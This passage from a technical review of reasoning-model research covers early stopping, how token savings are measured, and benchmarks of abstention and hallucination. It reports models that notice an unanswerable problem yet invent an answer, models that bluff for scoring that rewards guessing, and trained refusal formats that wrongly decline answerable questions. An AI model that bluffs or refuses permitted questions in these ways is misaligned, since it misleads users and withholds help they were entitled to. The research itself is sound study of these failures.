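With α = 4, an attention weight of 0.1% becomes 5.2%. For R1-Distill-14B under DEER, this change cut the rate of second markers from 16.3% to 3.8% and the average answer from 1,252 to 667 tokens, while accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. Boosting the marker that opens the thinking, or the token ten places before the inserted one, by the same amount brought no clear improvement. The effect therefore depends on attention to the closing marker, not on disturbing the model in general.

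Low attention explains much less of QwQ-32B's behaviour. With a smaller boost (α = 2), its rate of second markers under DEER fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. It also wrote a second marker 60.3% of the time when it started from an empty trace, while the other models almost never did. Koh and colleagues suggest that QwQ-32B learned this pattern in training.

Preventing the model from writing a second marker doesn't solve the problem. Setting that token's probability to zero eliminated second markers by construction, but R1-Distill-14B's answers grew to 2,189 tokens and its accuracy fell to 69.4%.

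Adding a sentence before the inserted marker worked much better. It was written in the model's voice and said the final answer would follow. Second markers almost disappeared (0.1%), the average answer shrank to 444 tokens, and accuracy was 74.6%. With answers of that length, DEER would save 21% of R1-Distill-14B's tokens instead of 4%. The test covers only one model and one stopping method. The change adds a few tokens and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

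Resumed reasoning sometimes makes up for a stop that came too soon. On the 99 MATH-500 questions where R1-Distill-14B had resumed reasoning after a stop by DEER, boosting attention to the marker cut accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. DEER stopped too soon on one of these problems, which asks for the minimum of a sum of square roots. Without the boost, the model kept reasoning in its answer, wrote 4,379 tokens there, and found the right value, 70√2. With the boost, it stopped after 677 tokens and gave 10√65.

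### When a forced answer is wrong but the model would have got there

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection—Extraction Gap*, measured what a model loses if it has to answer with no room to resume. They took complete traces from Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-120B and cut them after each tenth of their length. From each cut, they tried two ways of getting an answer:

1. To test free continuation, they let the model carry on to the end eight times and counted how many of the answers were right.
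2. To force an answer, they added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and an open answer box, then took the most probable completion of at most 64 tokens.

On 70% of MATH-500 problems, at least six of eight continuations from the first tenth of a Qwen3-32B trace reached the right answer. Forcing the model to answer at that same point produced the right answer on only 34%. On 208 of the 500 problems, the model got the answer when it could continue but not when it had to answer immediately.

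In one of these problems, the model has to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations were right, but the forced answer was 50, and it still had the wrong sign after 80% of the trace. In another problem, f(x) = 2^x and the model has to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). The correct answer is 256, but when forced to answer, the model gave 4, which is f(f(1)), an intermediate value in the calculation.

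The wording of the forcing phrase changed the size of the gap between the two methods but didn't cause the gap. Wang and Zhu tried five wordings on three models, and the gap ranged from 39 to 94 points. It shrank as the trace went on. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 54 points after 10% of the trace to about 5 after 70%.

Their explanation is that the model already has the answer and the forcing phrase disturbs it. In their notation, the gap is at most the total variation distance between free and forced outputs, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event:

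$$P_{\text{free}}(a^*)-P_{\text{forced}}(a^*)\le d_{TV}(P_{\text{free}},P_{\text{forced}})$$

Here a* is the right answer. The inequality follows from the definition of the distance. It shows that the phrase changes the output a great deal, but it would also hold for a model that hadn't worked out the answer yet.

A simpler explanation is that the model had time to solve the problem in the continuations but not in the forced answers. The average continuation from the first tenth was 2,276 tokens long. On problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, eight attempts from scratch gave the right majority answer 87.6% of the time, and continuations from the first tenth were right 89.0% of the time, so that part of the trace added very little. Replacing 30% of its tokens with random ones also made hardly any difference. This may only mean that the model could start again, though Wang and Zhu take it as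 a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. On easy questions, the probes in *Reasoning Theater* give better evidence that a model settles on an answer early.

Either explanation is a problem for methods that use trial answers, because a wrong trial answer doesn't show that the trace is failing. An abstention rule that treats it as failure would make the model give up on questions it was about to solve. Stopping at the first forced answer reduced accuracy on MATH-500 by 41 to 62 points, but this rule is much cruder than DEER's because it accepts the answer regardless of confidence.

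### A serial saving that leaves out the continuations

Wang and Zhu propose taking the answer from the continuations instead. Their system samples eight continuations at each tenth of a trace. If enough of them agree, it stops the original trace and returns the majority answer. They report that a version that checks all nine points avoids 70–78% of serial generation and raises accuracy by 1 to 5 points on the Qwen3 models. A version that stops at the first success saves 68–73% and leaves accuracy unchanged.

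The percentages count only tokens in the original trace, so they leave out the eight continuations. Wang and Zhu acknowledge this and estimate that total tokens on MATH-500 rise to between 3.6 and 5.0 times the original. That estimate may be too low. In the runs where they measured continuation length for Qwen3-32B, an average full trace had about 2,400 tokens. A system that stops after a tenth of that trace generates 240 tokens and then eight continuations of 2,276 tokens each. The total is about 18,400 tokens, or 7.7 times the original.

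The method may not save time either. Wang and Zhu argue that users wait less because the continuations can run in parallel. But one continuation is about as long as the rest of the original trace, so the longest chain is 240 + 2,276 = 2,516 tokens, slightly more than the full trace. If six of eight answers must agree, the system also has to wait for at least six continuations to finish.

The accuracy gains may also not hold in deployment. Wang and Zhu define their trigger by the share of continuations that are correct, which requires an answer key. If their simulations used this definition, the system could stop early only when the answer was probably right. A deployed system would have to rely on agreement among continuations, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. In a small check on GPQA-Diamond, at least six of eight continuations agreed on 4 of 10 questions that the model got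 wrong.

### Comparing runs at the same length

Developers can also shorten traces without cutting them off, by asking for brevity in the prompt or by training the model with several levels of reasoning effort. A shorter trace could mean the model reaches the right answer in fewer tokens, or only that it stops sooner. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) distinguished between these possibilities by comparing runs at the same number of reasoning tokens.

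The experiment used the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question. Qwen3-14B was run on each question twice, once normally and once with an extra instruction, and both runs were examined at the same limit, such as 512 tokens. If a run had already finished, its answer was kept. If it hadn't, the reasoning was closed with a sentence about limited time, and the option letter the model rated most probable was taken as its answer.

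It might seem fairer to compare only unfinished runs, since those have all done the same amount of reasoning. But the model finishes some questions sooner than others, so the set of unfinished runs changes with the limit. These are results for Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro without any extra instruction:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Runs still unfinished | Accuracy of unfinished runs | Accuracy of all runs |
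|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| 512 | 80.6% | 52.4% | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 31.0% | 50.3% | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 5.8% | 51.7% | 76.6% |

Allowing 8,192 tokens of reasoning raises accuracy by 26 points over all runs, but by almost nothing in the runs still unfinished at that limit. Those runs are mostly on the questions the model finds hardest, and reasoning has already helped with many of the others. An instruction that makes the model finish easy questions sooner leaves a larger share of hard questions among the unfinished runs, so accuracy in those runs can fall even if the instruction harms none of them.

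### Asking for a shorter trace

One prompt gave Qwen3-14B a token limit and instructed it to use a suitable strategy and answer once it had enough evidence. This prompt shortened typical traces by 12–17%. At the same number of tokens, however, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA-Diamond and from −0.9 to +2.0 points on MMLU-Pro. Only the 2.0-point gain, at 512 tokens, was clearly above zero.

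The size of the token budget in the prompt had little effect on trace length. On GPQA-Diamond, the median trace was about 3,740 tokens with a budget of 512 and 3,925 with a budget of 16,384. Only 1.9% of traces met the 512-token limit. A token budget in a prompt is therefore only a request for brevity, and a system that needs a firm limit has to enforce it outside the model.

The 12–17% figure is also a change in the geometric mean of output length, but what a user pays depends on the arithmetic mean. Suppose the outputs for three questions shrink from 1,000 to 800 tokens each and the output for a fourth grows from 10,000 to 12,000. The geometric mean falls by 11%, but the total rises by 11%, from 13,000 to 14,400 tokens.

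A plainer instruction did better: "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." In a separate experiment with eight runs per MMLU-Pro question, it cut the median trace from 1,083 to 679 tokens. At a limit of 512 tokens, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.5%, a gain of 3.8 points. Carlon and colleagues traced the gain to four groups of paired runs:

| State at 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Change in accuracy within the group | Points added to overall accuracy |
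|---|---|---|---|
| Neither run finished | 61.9% | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| Only the concise run finished | 17.8% | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Only the ordinary run finished | 1.7% | −7.5 | −0.1 |
| Both runs finished | 18.7% | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Most of the gain came from pairs in which both runs were still reasoning, so the instruction did more than make the model stop sooner. Some of that gain could have come from the instruction still being in the prompt when the model had to answer. When the researchers removed it at that point, the gain among unfinished pairs fell from 4.0 points but was still 2.7, which suggests that the reasoning itself had improved.

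Counting only finished answers would have exaggerated the benefit. The share of runs that finished with a correct answer within 512 tokens rose by 13.8 points, from 18.2% to 31.9%. But the ordinary runs could already answer many of those questions correctly when stopped, so overall accuracy rose by much less. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was 1.0 point, which could have been chance.

### Lower effort settings

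The GPT-OSS models have three effort settings, none of which specifies a number of tokens. For each question, Carlon and colleagues let the model finish at low or medium effort, then cut off a high-effort run at the same length. For example, if a low-effort run stopped after 400 tokens, they compared its answer with the one available after the first 400 tokens at high effort.

The completed lower-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate, across two model sizes, two tests and two lower settings. This doesn't mean that the model reasons better at low effort, because the comparison is made when the lower-effort run has finished and the higher-effort run is usually still in progress. Wang and Zhu's results suggest that an answer forced at such a point can be far worse than the one the run would have reached.

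The cause is clearer at a fixed limit of 512 tokens. At this limit, GPT-OSS-120B was 19.0 points more accurate on GPQA-Diamond at low effort than at high effort, and 15.8 of those points came from questions on which only the low-effort run had finished. Such questions contributed the most in all eight comparisons, between 3.4 and 15.8 points. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and none of the differences within those pairs was statistically clear.

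Low effort is a good choice under a tight deadline, but higher effort can be more accurate if there is time to finish. On a set of olympiad problems, GPT-OSS-120B solved 61% at low effort and 71% at medium effort when both runs were allowed to finish.

Finishing early also made wrong answers look more certain. The model gave the right option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21–36% of the completed lower-effort runs, compared with 0.2–12% of the high-effort runs cut at the same length. Log loss (−ln p, where p is the probability given to the right option) penalises such errors heavily. It is 9.2 when p is 1 in 10,000 and 0.7 when p is one half. By this measure the lower-effort runs were worse in all eight comparisons, even though they were more accurate. A system that uses token probability to decide when to abstain could therefore let confident errors through more often after switching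 to low effort, unless it sets a new threshold.

### What a report of savings should include

Carlon and colleagues recommend separate figures for right answers finished before a deadline, answers from stopped runs, differences among unfinished runs, and the probability on the right answer. The results on forced stops add several more. A fair report of savings needs these measurements:

1. **The mean number of tokens per question, counting everything the system generates.** This includes the answer, trial answers and any extra continuations. QwQ-32B's saving under DEER falls from 44% to 9% once the count includes the answer, and Wang and Zhu's 70–78% saving becomes a several-fold increase. A median or geometric mean can hide a few very long runs.
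2. **Answer length with and without the early stop.** Counting second markers isn't enough, because Qwen3-14B's answers doubled in length with hardly any.
3. **The longest chain of tokens, or preferably the measured time.** Wang and Zhu's continuations can run in parallel, but each is as long as the reasoning it replaces.
4. **Accuracy over all questions at fixed token limits, with the share of runs finished.** Unfinished runs alone made thousands of tokens of reasoning look useless, and finished answers alone made the concise instruction look more than three times as helpful as it was.
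5. **The accuracy of the same model when it can finish.** Without this, the advantage of low effort at a deadline looks like better reasoning.
6. **How the system gets an answer from a stopped run.** The same partial trace of Qwen3-32B gave the right answer to 34% of problems when forced, and usually gave it to 70% when the model could continue.
7. **The probability on the right answer, if the system uses confidence to abstain.** The lower-effort GPT-OSS runs gained accuracy while their errors became more confident.

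## Whether released models decline when they should

Most people use a language model without the probes and stopping rules described so far, so the model itself has to decide when to decline. It may decline because it doesn't know the answer, although somebody does, or because the question can't be answered as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second case, in which someone asks how much Prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg but doesn't mention the dog's weight, which a model couldn't work out even if it knew more.

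### Questions with an answer the model doesn't know

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, filtered out ambiguous ones and tested the rest on leading models to make sure they were hard. Models answer without access to search or documents. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

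One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted. A second model grades the answers.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the test reports three measures:

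$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. It doesn't mean that half its answers were wrong. The difference matters when comparing models, as in this invented example with 1,000 questions and no partially correct answers:

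| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 300 |
| Wrong | 120 | 210 |
| Declined | 80 | 490 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 30% |
| Selective accuracy | 87% | 59% |
| Net score | 68 | 9 |

Model A has twice the hallucination rate of model B but gives 90 fewer wrong answers, because it declines or answers incorrectly only 200 questions in total. Learning more can even raise a model's hallucination rate. If model A learned the answers to 40 of the questions it now declines, its rate would rise from 60% to 75%, even though it would give the same number of wrong answers.

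The rate also treats every wrong answer as a failure to decline, even when the model had good reason to answer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 600 questions at 90% confidence and declines the other 400. It gets 60 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 13%, although few people would want it to decline when it is that confident.

### Results on AA-Omniscience

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it answered about half of the questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus had a slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but the best net score, 4.8, because it declined more often.

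Models have improved a lot since then. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. In October, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark, which removed questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once.

The table gives results from the start of November 2026, mostly from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from an article the company published in late October. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the others, and selective accuracy ignores partially correct answers.

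| Model and effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Selective accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59%* | 11% | 5%* | 93%* | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65%* | 50% | 17%* | 79%* | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 68% | 69%* | 22%* | 76%* | 46 |

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 4% at high effort. Its net score was not among the top three, so its accuracy must have been below 50%. It answered between 2% and 4% of the questions incorrectly.

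GPT-6.2 Astra, released later in November, had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate on this test. If GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 68% of the questions correctly, as Fable 5.1 did, it gave wrong answers to about 19%. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was lower, at 51%, but it was measured on the older set of questions.

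Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Claude Opus 5.5, and about 13 fewer wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The two models ran at different effort settings, so the comparison isn't quite even.

In practice, too, a model with a higher hallucination rate can give fewer wrong answers. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Claude Opus 5.5 has almost twice that hallucination rate but was wrong on 17% of a harder set.

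Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, penalises guessing more than the net score does. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the index and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A guess improves the net score on average if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. To improve the index, a guess by a model with the results of Claude Opus 5.5 would need more than about an 80% chance, because the hallucination rate divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model misses, which is small.

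None of these measures shows whether declining saved computation. Jackson and colleagues report cost separately, as the total price of all tokens, including reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning cost 8 cents whether the model then answers or declines. Across the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task at maximum effort and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, but those averages include tasks much longer than answering a factual question.

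The prompt also makes the models look more cautious than they probably are in everyday use, since few users tell a model that declining is better than being wrong.

### Questions that have no answer

AbstentionBench tests whether models decline when a question can't, or shouldn't, have a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and built a collection of 20, with more than 35,000 questions in six overlapping groups. Apart from the dog's dose, the examples here are invented:

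| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | How many planets in our galaxy have life? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Answer may have changed since training | Who won last week's election? |
| Answer depends on the person | Is jazz better than opera? |
| Missing details | How much Prednisone should my dog get at 5 mg/kg? |
| Unclear what the user means | How far is it to Springfield? |

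Three of the datasets consist of ordinary mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out the flaw in the question also counts as abstaining. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people checked.

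The 20 models were from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions that nobody can answer to nearly zero on medical cases with missing details. Size made almost no difference among Llama models of 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models, s1.1 32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with the ordinary models each was built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions. The reasoning traces often contained expressions of doubt, but a definite answer followed. Allowing more reasoning tokens raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further.

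Two pairs of models are a small sample, but Tülu 3, a series of models with published checkpoints from each stage of training, shows the same pattern. The models got worse at abstaining during the stage where they learned from problems with checkable answers. A likely reason is that such training normally uses only problems that have an answer, so it never rewards a model for noticing that a problem has none.

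Later experiments support this explanation. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two reasoning models with reinforcement learning on a mix of complete problems and problems missing a premise. After training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking declined 64% of under-specified questions, up from 21%, and R1-Distill-14B declined 53%, up from 19%. Reasoning training therefore doesn't have to reduce abstention if it includes questions the model should decline.

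Models without such training still had this problem in 2026. Gu and colleagues found that open and commercial models declined only 19–41% of under-specified questions, although they did well on complete ones. The low end of that range corresponds to R1-Distill-14B, a small model from early 2025. Neither this result nor the 24% figure is good evidence about how the flagship models of autumn 2026 handle missing premises.

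### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

A model could answer an unanswerable question because it doesn't notice the flaw, or because it notices and answers anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models for the second failure. They used competition problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

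One problem is to compute (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3), but the operation ⊗ is never defined. The correct response is to point out the missing definition and decline. On problems like this, models sometimes made up the missing information, as when one added a $9.99 handling charge to a shopping problem. Other times they repeated the same reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, in some cases after noting repeatedly that the problem might lack information. R1-Distill-Llama-8B declined 17% of the problems, invented an answer to 28% and never finished the other 55%.

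Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed traces at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the traces that never finished, the model could reply "I don't know" at such a point. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often could, but this is weaker evidence because the request itself reveals that something is wrong. Stronger evidence came from a linear probe that, using only the hidden states, distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems more than 80% of the time by the end of the trace in most of the models.

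In the failed traces, "I don't know" came up less often as a trial answer, and the models gave it a lower probability when it did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the flaw but lack the confidence to interrupt their reasoning. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that those models were less sure the problem was flawed. Either way, the signal that the problem is flawed is strong enough for a probe to use.

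Their method runs the probe at natural breaks in the reasoning, such as before a "wait". If the estimated chance that the problem is unanswerable passes a threshold, the system inserts an instruction. It warns that information may be missing, forbids unstated assumptions and tells the model to stop and reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on any. The system also ends the reasoning early. These are the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems:

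| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | Tokens on unanswerable problems | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 5,088 → 2,419 | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 4,878 → 2,247 | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 3,820 → 2,621 | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 4,411 → 2,912 | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 3,713 → 2,311 | 66.6% → 65.0% |

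The method also worked on simpler word problems, where it raised the share of unanswerable ones that Qwen3-14B declined from 82% to 93%. In the main test, between 12% and 16% of the models' refusals lacked a correct explanation of what was wrong with the problem.

The last column reflects only some of the wrong refusals. If the system declines an answerable problem that the model would have got wrong, accuracy doesn't change, but the user still gets a misleading reply that the problem lacks information. The share of answerable problems wrongly declined is therefore at least as large as the fall in accuracy, which reaches 2.5 points.

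Ending the reasoning early is not enough by itself, as the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B show:

| | Declined | Invented an answer | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Early exit only | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Instruction only | 50% | 16% | 34% |
| Both | 74% | 15% | 11% |

Early exit stopped many traces that would have run to the limit, but some of them ended in an invented answer. DEER and Dynasor, the two stopping methods from earlier sections, had the same problem. With Qwen3-8B, Dynasor used only 1,710 tokens per unanswerable problem and declined 66% of these problems, while the new method used 2,912 tokens and declined 75%. A system that uses such a rule to save tokens may therefore give short, confident wrong answers to problems on which it would otherwise have run to the limit.

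### Judging the question before solving it

Gu and colleagues compared how often models recognised that a question lacked information with how often they declined to answer. They used a language model to judge recognition from each reasoning trace. R1-Distill-14B recognised that information was missing in 45% of the under-specified questions but declined only 19%, so it declined about 41% of the questions where it had recognised the problem.

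Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, moves the decision to the start of the trace. The model first checks what information the question provides and whether anything is missing, then writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and decline. The researchers taught the models this format with 1,091 examples and then used reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics. They tested the models on mathematics, history, science and medical questions.

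The table compares this with an ordinary prompt that tells the model to check for missing information first, and with the plain reinforcement learning described above. All figures are for under-specified questions.

| Model and method | Noticed the problem | Declined | Declined after noticing | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-14B, unchanged | 45% | 19% | 41% | 2,606 |
| With the prompt | 57% | 53% | 93% | 715 |
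| With plain reinforcement learning | 65% | 53% | 81% | 1,765 |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 89% | 89% | 99.8% | 349 |
| Qwen3-30B, unchanged | 53% | 21% | 40% | 2,839 |
| With the prompt | 73% | 66% | 90% | 960 |
| With plain reinforcement learning | 69% | 64% | 92% | 1,200 |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 73% | 72% | 99.3% | 343 |

(For Qwen3-30B after plain reinforcement learning, the paper's text gives 78% for noticing the problem, which would leave a larger gap.)

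The figures near 100% are less impressive than they look, because the format nearly guarantees them. A model that has to stop as soon as it writes "unanswerable" can't reason further and reverse that conclusion. But the format doesn't guarantee that the model will detect the problem. R1-Distill-14B got much better at detecting it, but Qwen3-30B did so no more often than it did with the prompt, and it still answered 28% of the under-specified questions.

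The models also began to decline questions they could have answered. These are the results on complete questions:

| Model and method | Wrongly declined | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-14B, unchanged | 0% | 91.8% | 1,687 |
| With the prompt | 0.4% | 89.1% | 1,047 |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 7.6% | 86.8% | 845 |
| Qwen3-30B, unchanged | 0% | 97.5% | 2,659 |
| With the prompt | 1.2% | 94.0% | 1,440 |
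| With Judge-Then-Solve | 5.3% | 93.4% | 810 |

Gu and colleagues call this a mild trade-off and argue that it is worthwhile where unsupported answers are dangerous. Its severity depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Suppose R1-Distill-14B receives 1,000 questions and 50 of them lack information. At these rates, with Judge-Then-Solve, it would correctly decline 44 and wrongly decline 72, so most of its refusals would be mistakes. With the prompt, it would correctly decline 26 and wrongly decline 4. Judge-Then-Solve may well be better for a medical service whose users often leave out symptoms. For general use, the prompt looks safer, and it needs no training.

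In the same example, about 88% of the tokens saved by Judge-Then-Solve would come from shorter solutions to the 950 answerable questions, and only 12% from refusals. Plain reinforcement learning on problems with missing premises also shortened responses to hard, answerable problems. On 450 olympiad problems, it cut Qwen3-30B's average response from 44,000 to 34,800 tokens, while the share solved at least once in eight attempts stayed at about 87%. R1-Distill-14B's responses shrank by only about 4%.

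The rewards used to train Judge-Then-Solve also show why it doesn't help with questions the model simply can't solve. Leaving out a small adjustment for length and a reward for following the format, the model receives:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete question | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Question with missing information | – | 1 | 2 |

Let q be the model's estimate of the chance that information is missing, and s its chance of solving the question if nothing is missing. Declining earns 2q on average and answering earns 1 + (1 − q)s, so declining pays only when

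$$q>\frac{1+s}{2+s}$$

This threshold is 50% if the model has no chance of solving the question and 66% if s is 90%. When the model is sure that a question is complete, q is zero and declining never increases its expected reward, however little it knows about the answer. A model trained this way learns to decline the question about the dog's dose, but the same rewards encourage it to guess on a hard AA-Omniscience question, which has no missing information.

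## Training a model to decline compared with filtering its answers

The rewards in Judge-Then-Solve, like most tests, encourage a model to guess whenever a question is complete. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a question asks for someone's birthday, guessing a random date has an expected score of 1/365, while declining scores 0. On any question scored this way, the model's best guess has a higher expected score than declining, however unsure the model is.

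Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine mark every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a false claim. Four of the ten use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

The paper also explains why models give so many wrong answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. This doesn't explain why a model still gives wrong answers after developers have trained it to be helpful, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the scoring. A 2026 version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, makes the same argument.

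They propose that tests state a confidence target t in the prompt. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't match its formula.) Multiplying these scores by 1 − t gives the rule of Terven and colleagues, so answering has a higher expected score than declining when the chance of being right is above t. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, a model that answers readily scores best when the penalty is low, and one that declines more often scores best when it is high. If the prompt does state it, a single model can adjust when it declines and score best at every penalty.

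"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding confidence targets, which tell a model how sure it must be before answering, to mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, which covers software repairs. It argues that a few specialised tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

### Objections to the proposal

The 2025 paper's argument rests on incentives rather than experiments. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the paper, OpenAI accepts that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. Training is what changes a model, and developers could penalise errors during training regardless of how the public tests are scored.

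Training that treats errors and abstentions alike seems to produce models that guess too much. Terven and colleagues found some direct evidence of this in an earlier phase of their work, when they compared a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else with a reward that penalised errors according to the threshold. On new questions, with errors penalised, Qwen3-14B trained with the second reward scored 0.17 points per question higher on TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and 0.31 higher on NQ-Open, which contains questions from web searches. Two smaller models also improved.

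Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that three outcomes are too few. A harmless slip and a dangerous error carry the same penalty, and the scoring has no category for a hedged answer or a biography with two false claims among twenty true ones. The target is also somewhat arbitrary, since the harm of an error depends on who is asking and why.

A more basic difficulty is that models may not follow a stated target. Without training, GPT-4o followed one only loosely, and until recently it was unclear whether training could fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes other researchers' argument that a single model lacks the capacity to suit every level of risk.

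### Rewarding an honest percentage

The simplest way to train a model to decline is to use a fixed penalty for errors. He et al. cite TruthRL, which penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, so the model learns to answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A user who needs a 90% threshold has to find or train another model.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train one model that works at every threshold. They call this behavioural calibration, following Kalai and colleagues. They first put a random threshold in each training prompt and used the matching penalty. This failed because the model declined at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold, and declined too often even when the threshold was zero.

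In the version that worked, the model writes a full answer followed by a confidence p, and an outside rule withholds the answer if p is below the user's threshold. The reward is the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. With v = 1 for a right answer and v = 0 for a wrong one, it comes to

$$R=2pv-p^2=v-(p-v)^2$$

If a model states confidence p and its true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q. For example, at q = 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected reward of 0.49, while stating 100% gives 0.40. When p = q, the expected reward is q², so the model also gets more reward by improving at the task.

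Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Their main measure is the natural logarithm of the improvement in the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, averaged over all thresholds. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | AUROC of stated confidence | Reported gain | Right answers per wrong one, no abstention | Averaged over thresholds |
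|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.084 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Trained on correctness only | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.101 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Trained to give one confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.802 | 0.65 | 1.46 |
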